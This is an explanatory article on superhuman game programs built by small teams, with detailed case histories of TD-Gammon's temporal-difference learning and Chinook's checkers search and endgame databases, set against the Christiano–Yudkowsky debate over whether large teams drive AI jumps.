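# Superhuman game and science results achieved by small teams on modest budgets

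## The claim being tested, and how the size of an effort is measured

Computer programs now play backgammon, checkers, chess, Go and poker better than the best people. In parts of science, such as weather forecasting, they have also outdone the best methods people had built by hand. Some of the famous results came from large companies. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Other results came from one to a dozen people, sometimes with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A single IBM researcher wrote TD-Gammon, which in the early 1990s played backgammon at about the level of the world's best players.

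People who study progress in AI disagree about what superhuman results in games and science depend on. One answer, the big-team explanation, is that these results come, or come fast, because a large, well-funded team enters a domain. Superhuman results from small projects are the obvious evidence against it. How strong that evidence is depends on which version of the claim a critic attacks and on what "small" means.

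### How a game program works

Most of the programs in this history combine search with an evaluation function. In a search, the program looks ahead by trying each legal move, then each reply, then each reply to that. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, produces about 1.5 million positions. No machine can follow all of these to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and the evaluation function scores each position it has reached. Up to a point, deeper search makes up for a cruder evaluation. This trade-off affects cost, because search uses computing on every move of every game (play-time compute), while a program that learns its evaluation function does most of its computing beforehand (training compute).

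Early programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand, assigning a set number of points to a rook or a safe king. A neural network replaces those rules with a formula that contains thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error.

The examples can come from records of human games or from self-play. In self-play, the program plays both sides, records who won, adjusts the network to predict such outcomes better, and then plays again with the improved network. This suits a small team well because the program generates its own training data. The team doesn't have to hire experts or collect games, and spends its money on computing time instead.

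Researchers usually report the computing a project used in core-hours or GPU-years. A core is one of the processing units in an ordinary computer chip, so a 16-core desktop running for a day uses 384 core-hours. A GPU, or graphics processor, does many small calculations at once, which neural networks need. A GPU-year is one GPU running for 8,760 hours, which costs about $17,500 at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. The amount of arithmetic in either unit depends on the hardware. A core sold in 2020 does far more in an hour than one sold in 1992, so these totals compare well only between projects of the same period.

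### Money, ideas and computation

The argument about team size grew out of a larger one about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of what people can do) would arrive abruptly or gradually. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and favoured the second. He reasoned that before anyone builds a very powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse version that already matters a great deal.

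AlphaGo looked like an awkward case for Christiano. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects powerful AI to arrive abruptly, pressed him on it in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano replied with the big-team explanation, saying that Go programs jumped in strength when the work passed from an individual programmer to a large team at DeepMind. Zen, a leading Go program before AlphaGo, was mostly one programmer's work. Christiano expects more generally that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. A few days later, in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that fast progress had been possible because there was "extremely little investment in playing better go".

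Christiano also tried to measure the jump on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If the difference is D, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 50 percent when D is zero, about 76 percent at 200 and about 91 percent at 400. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo a year. At that rate, the first AlphaGo was hardly a jump, because it was four or five years' worth of progress above the programs of four years earlier, and part of the gain came from more computing at play time. The later version that learned purely from self-play was about 3,200 Elo above the programs of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for play-time hardware and something more because self-play ratings exaggerate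 differences at the top. His estimate of the lead still rose as he worked through the figures, from five years to a best guess of about ten.

Yudkowsky distrusted this yardstick because he worried that anyone who searches the past for long enough will find a measure on which the event looks predictable. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* supports a position somewhere between the two men's views. Go programs were already improving through deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) before AlphaGo appeared, which reduces AlphaGo's lead but doesn't eliminate it. AlphaGo's own rating also varied with the hardware it ran on. But none of these figures can separate the effect of money from the effect of ideas, because a bigger team, more computing and a new combination of search with neural networks were all applied to Go within a few years of each other.

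Yudkowsky thinks the decisive fact about AlphaGo is that nobody else was trying to build it. He described DeepMind's group as a "medium-sized team of 15 people" with access to Google's specialised chips, and said that several other small groups were working on game programs but none on that design. He argued that AlphaGo broke the trend even though little of its technology was new. He thinks important advances very often happen this way, in areas with too little investment for two groups to pursue the same approach, and he cites the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor as precedents.

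So both men say that few people were working on Go. Christiano infers that the jump took little investment and that such jumps will not recur in heavily funded fields. Yudkowsky infers that fields with few people working on them are where one should look for jumps. Small projects are harder to use as evidence against Christiano, because his view predicts that small teams will do well in neglected games. A lone programmer who overtakes three hobbyists is consistent with that view, but a small team that overtakes a crowded and well-funded field would count against it, so in every case it matters who else was trying.

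Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, takes the small-group picture further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He describes a scenario in which a small team with very little computing goes from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, the "brain in a box in a basement" of the subtitle. He still takes the scenario seriously, though most of his colleagues think events have already refuted it. His main argument is that the design of the human brain has to fit in a rather small genome, so a powerful learning method can be simple. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level system. He grants that very profitable technologies rarely sit undiscovered for years and then appear suddenly, but his exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Games can show whether a small group with the right idea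 ever beats large budgets, but they are weak evidence about Byrnes's scenario because a board game has exact rules and a clear winner.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that general methods able to use more computation outperform methods that build in human knowledge in the long run. He draws on seventy years of AI research, starting with games. A program based on deep search beat Kasparov at chess while most computer-chess researchers were trying to build in knowledge of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when learning from self-play also contributed. One person with a general method and enough processors would fit Sutton's lesson, and as computing gets cheaper, a student may be able to achieve a result that once needed a company's budget. A small project that won with less computation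 by using more knowledge of the game would fit the lesson badly, although Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

### What one counterexample can refute

The claim that a superhuman result requires a large team covers every case, so one superhuman program built by one person refutes it, no matter how many large companies also succeed. The same program would be only weak evidence against the claim that a large team usually helps, because that claim is about frequency.

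In November 2021, Yudkowsky suggested to Christiano that an improvement as large as EfficientZero's might falsify Christiano's view. The program, published late that year, learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. They worked from an outside estimate that MuZero, the best earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as much play to do as well, though Christiano suspected the true figure was higher. He answered that his claims were about what is typically true. Large jumps should be rare where many people work on a problem and progress is slow and steady, and many people will usually be working on a problem when a lot of money is at stake. If an event he would have given a one in ten chance happens, he loses a little credibility, and he regains it from the many cases where nothing of the kind occurs.

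He also said that a big, valuable application achieved by a clever insight in an uncrowded field would count against his claim. He did not doubt that small groups can win in other cases. He thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate, and he pointed out that in late 2020 an academic group much smaller than DeepMind held the record on the two-hour Atari task.

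Testing the weaker claim, that size helps, requires data on failures as well as successes, and failures are hard to find. Suppose that 100 teams of three people try to build a superhuman program and five succeed, while ten teams of sixty try and six succeed. The five small successes disprove the claim that size is necessary, but size still helps a great deal, since large teams succeed 60 percent of the time and small ones 5 percent. Per person, however, the small teams do better, with one success for every 60 people compared with one for every 100 in the large teams. A history that recorded only the five small successes would leave out the data needed for either comparison. Comparisons in which only one thing changes are more useful than a longer list of winners, but they are also much rarer.

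### Four measures of size

Christiano called DeepMind's Go team large and Yudkowsky called it medium-sized. Both meant headcount, which is one of four quantities that people conflate when they call a project small. The others are the money spent, the computing used (whoever paid for it) and the earlier work the project built on. Two invented projects show how widely these measures can diverge.

| | Project A | Project B |
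|---|---|---|
| People | One student for two years | Ten engineers for two years |
| Money spent, apart from pay | $3,000 for a workstation | $35,000, nearly all for computing |
| Computing in the final run | 2 million core-hours, free, at a national computing centre | 2,688 core-hours: one 16-core machine for a week |
| Earlier work inherited | A free, strong program and a published training method | Almost nothing |

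Project A had fewer people and less cash than Project B, but it used more than 700 times as much computing. The student's free allocation, which taxpayers funded, was worth $60,000 at an assumed price of three cents per core-hour. Project A therefore doesn't show that superhuman play needs little computing, nor does Project B show that it needs few people.

People most often forget to count inherited work, partly because it has no natural unit. It includes published methods, free software, records of expert games, and the knowledge that a thing can be done, which spares a later team the fear of spending two years on something impossible. According to Christiano, for example, EfficientZero combined the search used in MuZero with the better prediction method of the academic record-holder, and a simple combination of the two earlier methods would already have beaten the record. A replication,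 meaning a later system that reaches a level already shown to be possible, can therefore be cheap, and we can infer little from its cost about what the first system had to cost.

Reports of cheap results usually quote the price of the final training run. For Project B that is about $80, which would be accurate but leaves out the project's other costs. The ten engineers' pay came to about $4 million over two years, assuming $200,000 each per year. Before the run that worked, they made perhaps 400 others of the same length, which either crashed or tested settings that turned out badly. Those runs add about $32,000, and the test matches used computing too. The $80 is roughly one fifty-thousandth of the project's total cost.

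The cost of the final run is still useful to know. It is what someone who already had the finished method would pay to run it once, and it sets an upper limit on how much computing the method itself needs. When the developers of the poker program Pluribus put its training cost at under $150, they showed that computing a strong poker strategy does not take a supercomputer, but not that $150 would have been enough to develop the method.

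### When a program counts as superhuman

A superhuman game program is one that reliably beats the best human players, and many claims offer weak evidence of that reliability. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. If two players are exactly equal and draws are impossible, a given one of them will win at least four games out of five nearly 19 percent of the time. Sixteen wins in twenty games is the same proportion, but a given one of two equal players will do at least that well only about 0.6 percent of the time. A short match against a champion is therefore weak statistical evidence, and the rest has to come from later games.

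Games with dice or cards need far more play. Poker researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Suppose the result of a single hand typically varies by ten big blinds, or 10,000 mbb, in either direction. The uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so after 10,000 hands it is still about 100 mbb, and a real advantage of 50 mbb per hand would be hard to distinguish from luck. Reducing the uncertainty to 25 mbb takes 160,000 hands, unless the researchers can correct for luck.

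The choice of opponents matters as much as the calculation of an effort's size. Beating strong amateurs does not show that a program can beat the best players, and professionals may play below their usual standard when nothing is at stake and the time limit is unfamiliar. Christiano and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with the Go programs of 2012. Yudkowsky doubted that the programs had reached the amateur rank Christiano gave them, or suspected that they had reached it only under narrow conditions, such as particular time limits. Ratings that a program earns against earlier versions of itself are weaker evidence still, since it may only have learned to exploit its predecessors' habits. The most demanding test gives top players a reason to try and enough games to find the program's weaknesses and use them.

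In science, a program is compared with the best previous method made by people. This comparison is usually cleaner than in games because both methods forecast the same days of weather, or work on the same open problem, and anyone can check the results. But if the test cases were already in the training data, the program may only be reproducing answers from that data.

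## Case history: TD-Gammon, one researcher's backgammon program

Backgammon is a dice race in which two players move fifteen checkers each in opposite directions around a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A player can hit an opposing checker that stands alone (a blot) and send it back to the start, or build a wall of checkers to block the opponent. Winning before the opponent has taken off any checkers is a gammon and counts double. A doubling cube lets either player offer to double the stakes during the game.

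The dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with about 35 in chess. A backgammon program therefore depends mostly on its evaluation function. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University wrote one by hand in the 1970s, and in 1979 his program BKG beat the reigning world champion in a short match. Berliner then analysed the games and concluded that the champion had played better but the program had luckier rolls.

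Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, started with neural networks that imitated people. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Backgammon Evaluations* (Tesauro, 1988) described networks that learned from positions a human expert had scored and played better than the best commercial program. Their successor, Neurogammon, learned from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides, with his moves as the right answers. He gave it the positions of the checkers and some numbers, worked out by hand, that summarised what an expert looks for. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs, but played only at a strong intermediate level.

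Imitation was limited because a network that copies Tesauro's moves also copies his mistakes. Better teachers would not have removed the problem, because experts could be wrong too. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro pointed out that over the previous twenty years, experts had abandoned many beliefs about the game that nearly all of them had shared.

### The learning rule

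Tesauro trained his next program, TD-Gammon, through self-play instead of with a teacher. A game lasts 50 or 60 moves and the winner is known only at the end, so the program has to work out which positions contributed to the result. Tesauro used TD(λ), a method Richard Sutton had published in 1988. TD stands for temporal difference, the change in the program's estimate from one move to the next. If the network gives White a 60 percent chance of winning and then, one roll later, a 70 percent chance, the first estimate was probably a little low, and the method raises it without waiting for the end of the game.

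After each move, the rule changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) as follows:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

The index t counts the moves, and w(t) is the network's set of weights at move t. Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at that move, in the simplest case White's chance of winning. The learning rate α, a small constant, sets the size of each correction. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much the estimate for an earlier position k would change if each weight rose slightly. λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far back the correction reaches. When λ is 0, the correction changes only the latest estimate, and when λ is 1, it reaches every earlier position at full strength.

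This example uses a single weight after three positions, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the values Tesauro used in his 1992 experiments. The estimates and gradients are invented.

| Position k | Estimate Y(k) | Gradient for this weight | λ^(3−k) | Gradient × λ^(3−k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.300 |

The last column adds up to 0.468. If the estimate for the fourth position is 0.70, the difference is 0.10, and the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.468 = 0.00468. With λ = 0 the rise would be 0.003, and with λ = 1 it would be 0.006. The program makes the same calculation for every weight after every move. At the end of the game, the actual result, 1 for a White win and 0 for a loss, replaces the next estimate. Information from outside the network enters only at this point, and over many games it spreads back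 to earlier positions.

The program scores the position after each legal move and chooses the move that leads to the best position for the side to play. In the first games the weights are random, so the moves are random too.

### The training runs and their cost

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) began with simplified endgames, where he could check the network against exact winning chances. He then trained a single network on the whole game. He did not expect this to work, and intended it as a baseline for more sensible schemes, such as splitting the game into phases.

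The network received 198 numbers describing where the checkers stood and whose turn it was, with no information about strategy. It had up to 40 hidden units, or intermediate nodes, and the largest version had about 8,000 weights. Before training, the networks won about 1 percent of games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. Tesauro estimated that human beginners would win about 40 percent of games against Gammontool and experts about 75 percent. After 200,000 games of self-play, the 40-unit network won 66.2 percent. It also won exactly half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, which used hand-made features that the network lacked.

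Tesauro also trained networks with the same input coding on more than 15,000 positions in which he had marked the best move. The best of these won 59.4 percent of its games against Gammontool, but only 45 percent of 10,000 games against the best self-play network. The comparison is unusually well controlled because Tesauro built both networks and changed little except the source of the training examples. Yet on a test set of positions, the networks trained on his choices agreed with an expert's moves more often than the self-play networks did. Tesauro suggested that they imitated an expert's style well enough to reach complicated positions they couldn't handle, while a self-taught network at least learns to handle the positions its own play produces. Tesauro was the only expert who supplied training moves, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play would have beaten training on a large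 collection of games by world champions.

The 40-unit network took two weeks to train on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, or 336 core-hours on its one processor, and the smallest network took several hours. Version 2.1, the strongest that Tesauro described in 1995, trained on 1.5 million games. That would take about fifteen weeks at the speed of the 1992 run, though a larger network would need longer and a faster machine less. Neither figure includes abandoned runs. Even so, one person with one good workstation could do the whole project.

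The self-taught network of 1992 was not yet a world-class player. The versions that challenged champions also used Neurogammon's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability that the opponent will hit a blot. A network with these features had already reached 71 percent against Gammontool when the 1992 paper went to press. Tesauro (1994), in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, rated the network without them at a strong intermediate level and the latest version with them close to the world's best. How much of the gain came from the features is unclear, because the later versions also had more training and, from version 2.0, a two-move search. But the strongest versions combined a general learning method with expert knowledge, so TD-Gammon's reputation as a program that learned from nothing fits only the weaker version.

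### Results against the best players

TD-Gammon lost all four of its recorded series against top players. In the table, the average is the net result in points divided by the number of games.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0, 1992 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
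| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.0, 1998 | Malcolm Davis, then world champion | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

These results are near parity and do not show that TD-Gammon was clearly better or worse than its opponents. If the result of one game, including the doubling cube, typically varies by three points in either direction, luck alone would typically move the total by about 19 points over 40 games and 30 over 100. Every loss in the table is smaller than this effect. Measuring an advantage to within 0.05 points per game would take about 3,600 games, which is more than anyone plays against a world champion.

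Expert analysis of individual moves is more informative, if less objective. Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class opponents, and that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4. He put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best players and thought it would be favoured in a long session because it never got tired or careless. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, went through dozens of its games and told Tesauro that its positional judgment was far better than his own, though he still claimed to be better at technical endings.

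Woolsey checked the difficult decisions with rollouts, which play out the game thousands of times after each candidate move, with different dice, and compare the average results. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the 1998 games at length and reached similar conclusions. The program may have played at a superhuman level apart from one terrible doubling decision, which lowered its expected score by about 0.9 points and probably lost it the match. Tesauro had added the doubling method after training, using a formula from the 1970s, so the network had never learned doubling from self-play.

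TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, where it risked a hit but might soon form part of a strong position. In 1992, Robertie published a rollout by TD-Gammon in which splitting the two rearmost checkers came out better. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from competition. Using a program's own rollouts to prove that its moves are right is somewhat circular. The tournament results are independent evidence, although the players could have won for other reasons.

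Programs of the same family later became clearly better than the best human players. The best known are GNU Backgammon, free software written by volunteers, and eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program, neither of which was made by a large laboratory. Serious players use such programs to count their own errors.

### Why so little computing was enough

Two weeks on a workstation was enough to learn a game with more than 10^20 possible positions partly because a network can choose good moves without accurate estimates. TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the differences between good and bad moves are often much smaller. But the positions that a player can reach with one roll look alike, so the network's errors are similar for all of them and cancel when it compares moves. Tesauro gave an example in which two moves really win 84.6 and 84.0 percent of the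 time. A network that estimates 84.2 and 84.3 percent picks the wrong move, even though it is much more accurate than one that estimates 71.9 and 62.1 percent and picks the right move.

The rest of Tesauro's explanation is that backgammon's dice push games into new positions, even if the program always plays the move it rates highest. In a game without chance, a program that plays this way may see the same few positions again and again, and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself.

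Dice also help to guarantee that games end, and without a result the program would have nothing to learn from. Checkers move backwards only after a hit, so even two random players finish eventually, typically after several hundred or several thousand moves. In a game without dice, two random players might repeat a cycle of moves forever unless the rules forbade it.

The quantity the network has to learn is also unusually smooth. Because of the dice, a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, perfect play from any position gives a win, a draw or a loss, and moving a pawn one square can change that result.

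Finally, a crude evaluation function already plays decent backgammon. In its first few thousand games, the network learned rules that amount to adding up fixed values, such as "blots are bad" and "points are good" (making a point means putting two or more checkers on it). Such a function, called linear, plays backgammon better than a typical human beginner. This gave the network a sensible base from which to learn exceptions. For example, holding the 7 point is valuable early on but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home.

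Tesauro roughly estimated how many games the training should take. The result of a game carries one bit of information, or two if it includes whether the win was a gammon. A network with several thousand weights, each needing perhaps four to eight bits of precision, should therefore need tens of thousands of games, and his networks actually needed 50,000 to 200,000.

### Pollack and Blair's test

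If the game did so much of the work, a much worse learning method should have learned backgammon too. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tried about the simplest method available, hill-climbing. They took a network of 3,980 weights, set them all to zero and called it the champion. They then repeated the following steps:

1. Add small random changes to the champion's weights to make a challenger.
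2. Play two pairs of games between them, using the same dice for both games of a pair with the sides reversed.
3. If the challenger wins at least three of the four, move the champion's weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. Otherwise leave them alone.

The method does not estimate who is winning or assign credit to particular moves. Pollack and Blair made only small adjustments because a weak challenger can win four games by luck. They later required the challenger to win five games out of six, and then seven out of eight.

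The champion's win rate against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices, rose from zero to 40 percent over 100,000 rounds. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule, only one of the ten players was competitive, because the stricter requirements came too early in the other runs. Pollack and Blair then tied the schedule to how often challengers were winning, and all ten players became competitive. The best player they evolved won about 45 percent of its games against Pubeval.

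Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped but was "not essential" to Tesauro's success, which they attributed mainly to self-play and the character of the game. They added one feature of backgammon to Tesauro's list: as long as the two sides can still hit each other, each side's chance of winning usually stays between about 15 and 85 percent. An early blunder rarely decides the game, so later moves still affect the result and the program can learn from them.

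In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) objected that Pollack and Blair's network did not play at a similar level to his 1992 networks. Pollack and Blair had no direct comparison because Tesauro had never tested those networks against Pubeval. When he did, the one with 20 hidden units, the same number as theirs, won nearly 56 percent of its games. By his conversion, the gap between that and their network's 40 to 45 percent is worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

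He also suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear strategy. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, so a network able to learn exceptions should beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his network won 41 percent of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were so small when progress stopped that it behaved like a linear function. Hill-climbing seems to have learned the easy part of backgammon and then stalled. Other evolutionary methods may get further, since *GP-Gammon* (2005) reported that a program evolved by a different technique won 58 percent of 1,000 games against Pubeval.

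Tesauro has the better argument about playing strength. But Pollack and Blair are right that backgammon is forgiving enough for a learning method with almost no intelligence in it to reach a respectable level, and that matters more for the big-team explanation. Success at low cost in such a game is little evidence of what success in a harder one would cost.

### The same method in Go

Tesauro expected trouble with Go, the harder game, because it has no dice and the value of a stone depends heavily on the stones around it, so a linear function might play worse than a beginner. In 1993, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski reported in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* that they had trained a network with 40 hidden units by self-play on a small nine-by-nine board, making it choose moves partly at random to replace the missing dice. The network needed 659,000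 games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak public-domain program, whereas a backgammon network with as many hidden units had matched a computer champion after 200,000.

The new network predicted who would end up owning each point on the board, whereas the first had predicted only the final margin. It also detected the same patterns everywhere on the board and treated black and white as mirror images. It had fewer than 500 weights and, trained by self-play alone, narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games, about 220 times fewer than the first network had needed. Another version trained against Wally and then against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. Within 3,000 games, it could beat Many Faces set to a low playing level.

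Three researchers with a good idea cut the number of training games by a factor of more than 200, but their Go program was still weak. Go programs of the time were barely better than human beginners, and it took a large project, more than twenty years later, to beat the best human players.

### What one case can show

TD-Gammon is a fair example of a program reaching the level of the world's best players without a large team or computing budget. It is a weaker example of superhuman play, because its match results don't establish that it was better than the best humans.

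The project was small in headcount and computing, but it drew on substantial funding, experience and earlier research. IBM employed Tesauro as a full-time researcher, and he had published on backgammon networks since at least 1988. He used Sutton's learning rule and the standard method of training neural networks, along with the features from his own earlier program and what he had learned from building it. Once he had published, reproducing the result took little work. Boyan (1992), a master's student, wrote his own version of the method and confirmed Tesauro's results in a summer project.

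Tesauro also faced little competition, whereas overtaking a crowded field would have counted against Christiano's view. The best commercial program before TD-Gammon lost about two-thirds of a point per game to world-class players on Robertie's scale. The strongest earlier program overall was probably Berliner's, which was more than ten years old by then. No large team was working on backgammon with a comparable method, so we can't tell whether one would have reached the same level sooner.

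Within two years of TD-Gammon's first matches, another very small team applied the same learning rule to Go. TD-Gammon played at a near-champion level, but the Go program struggled against weak opponents. Team size and method barely differed, so most of the gap in results must come from the game.

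## Case history: Chinook and the hand-built checkers, Othello and Scrabble programs

Checkers (draughts in Britain) has no dice, so it lacks the randomness that helped TD-Gammon so much. It still suits a computer because a player usually has few legal moves and compulsory captures quickly reduce the number of pieces. The game is played on the 32 dark squares of an eight-by-eight board, and each side starts with twelve pieces, called checkers. A checker moves one square diagonally forward and captures by jumping over an enemy piece. A checker that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backwards. A player with no pieces or no legal move loses.

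Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. According to the university's announcement *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), he calls himself an "awful" player. His group wanted to beat the world champion and then solve the game, which means working out the result when neither side makes a mistake.

Hardly anyone else was trying to build a strong checkers program. In 1962, a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM had won a single game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master. According to *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996), the press inflated this into a claim that computers had conquered checkers, and researchers moved on to chess. But in 1965 Samuel's program lost all eight games it played against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then contesting the world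 title. By 1990 Chinook's main rivals were two commercial programs for home computers, each written by one person. Chinook's success is therefore only weak evidence against Christiano's view.

### Alpha-beta search

Chinook chose its moves by alpha-beta search, which reaches the same decision as searching every line to a given depth but skips lines that cannot change the answer. Suppose Chinook has three legal moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the resulting positions in hundredths of a checker, and higher scores are better for Chinook.

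| Chinook's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10 | skipped | skipped | 10 at most |
| C | 40 | −15 | skipped | −15 at most |

The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so move A guarantees Chinook 20. The first reply to B holds Chinook to 10, which makes B worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to, so the program doesn't score them. It abandons C after the second reply for the same reason, having scored six positions instead of nine. In a deeper tree, the program tracks two limits: alpha, the score it can already guarantee itself, and beta, the score the opponent can already hold it to. It stops searching any line that falls outside them.

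The savings grow quickly with depth. A search eight moves deep, with eight choices at each move, reaches about 16.8 million positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta needs to examine only about 8,200 of them, so it can look roughly twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

Checkers players have about eight legal moves when no capture is available and an average of 1.3 when one is. In tournament play, Chinook searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and often 30 or more along interesting lines.

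### Knowledge put in by hand

Chinook's evaluation function was a weighted sum of 25 features of a position, with separate weights for each of four phases of the game. Norman Treloar, the group's checkers expert, designed most of it. The group also tried to set the weights automatically, with neural networks and other methods, but none of the results could compete with hand tuning. Tesauro was having more success with learned weights in backgammon at about the same time.

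Some of the handwork was laborious. The group looked for positions that Chinook badly misjudged and found that about half the errors came from one trick, in which a player gives up a checker to jump two. Whether the trick works can depend on 28 of the 32 squares, so it was very hard to write reliable rules for it. The programmers instead reduced it to eight million patterns, ran a search on each in advance, and stored the answers in a one-megabyte table. Together with simple rules for two other patterns, the table removed about three-quarters of the major errors.

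Chinook also had an opening book, a stored library of good early moves. By 1996 it held 60,000 positions, mostly from published checkers literature. Martin Bryant, who wrote a rival commercial program, supplied much of the book under an agreement with the group. Chinook then checked every position, which took months, and corrected hundreds of them.

### Building a database backwards

Near the end of a game, Chinook didn't have to estimate who stood better. Its endgame databases covered every position with a few pieces left and recorded whether the side to move would win, lose or draw with perfect play. Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, explained how they built them, working backwards from finished games. For positions with N pieces, the procedure is roughly this:

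1. Mark every position as unknown.
2. Settle the positions in which the side to move must capture. A capture leaves fewer than N pieces, so a smaller database already contains the answer.
3. Go through the other positions. If any move leads to a position that the opponent loses, mark a win. If every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, mark a loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until a complete pass changes nothing.
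5. Mark whatever is still unknown as a draw, because neither side can force a win.

For example, if Black is to move and can jump White's last piece, Black wins. One move earlier, White is already lost if every move White has leads to a position like that. One move before that, Black is winning if at least one move leads to a position where White is lost. Each pass works out the exact result for positions one move further from the end of the game.

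The difficulty is the number of positions: about 7 million with four pieces on the board, 35 billion with seven and 406 billion with eight. Solving the eight-piece positions directly would have needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory and decades of a workstation's time. Lake and his colleagues divided the positions into slices by how many checkers and kings each side had and how far its leading checker had advanced. Checkers never move backwards and kings never turn back into checkers, so each slice depends only on slices the program has already finished. With some further division, a machine needed only 8 to 15 megabytes of memory at a time, and an ordinary desktop workstation could do the work while its owner was away.

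### The matches with Marion Tinsley

The world champion was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who had lost only a handful of games since 1950. Chinook finished second to him in the 1990 U.S. championship, which qualified it for a title match. The American and English federations refused to let a machine play for a human title. Tinsley, who wanted the match, resigned his championship, and the federations created a separate man-machine title for the winner.

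Tinsley and Chinook played in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games and lost two, and the other 33 were draws. Chinook forfeited one of its four losses in a drawn position and lost the other three because of opening mistakes. Chang (2007), in the *New York Times*, counted Tinsley's two defeats as only his sixth and seventh since 1950, though other tallies differ slightly.

Both sides had some luck that the score doesn't show. In the first game, Chinook was in trouble until it found a line leading to an endgame that its database listed as a draw. The group had computed only three-quarters of that database before the match. In *Man Versus Machine*, his account of the match, Schaeffer thought this work might have saved the game. The group later found errors in its databases and concluded that Chinook had been lucky, because the draw depended on wrong values. Tinsley also missed a win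 in the seventh game.

For the rematch, the group enlarged the databases from about 40 billion positions to 148 billion, gave Chinook twelve times as much opening knowledge, and ran it on a faster machine. The match began in Boston on 15 August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew on 18 August because of ill health and gave up the title to Chinook. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995.

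| Date | Opponent | Chinook's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | Tinsley (exhibition) | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| August 1992 | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| April 1994 | Derek Oldbury | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| July 1994 | Don Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| August 1994 | Tinsley (unfinished) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
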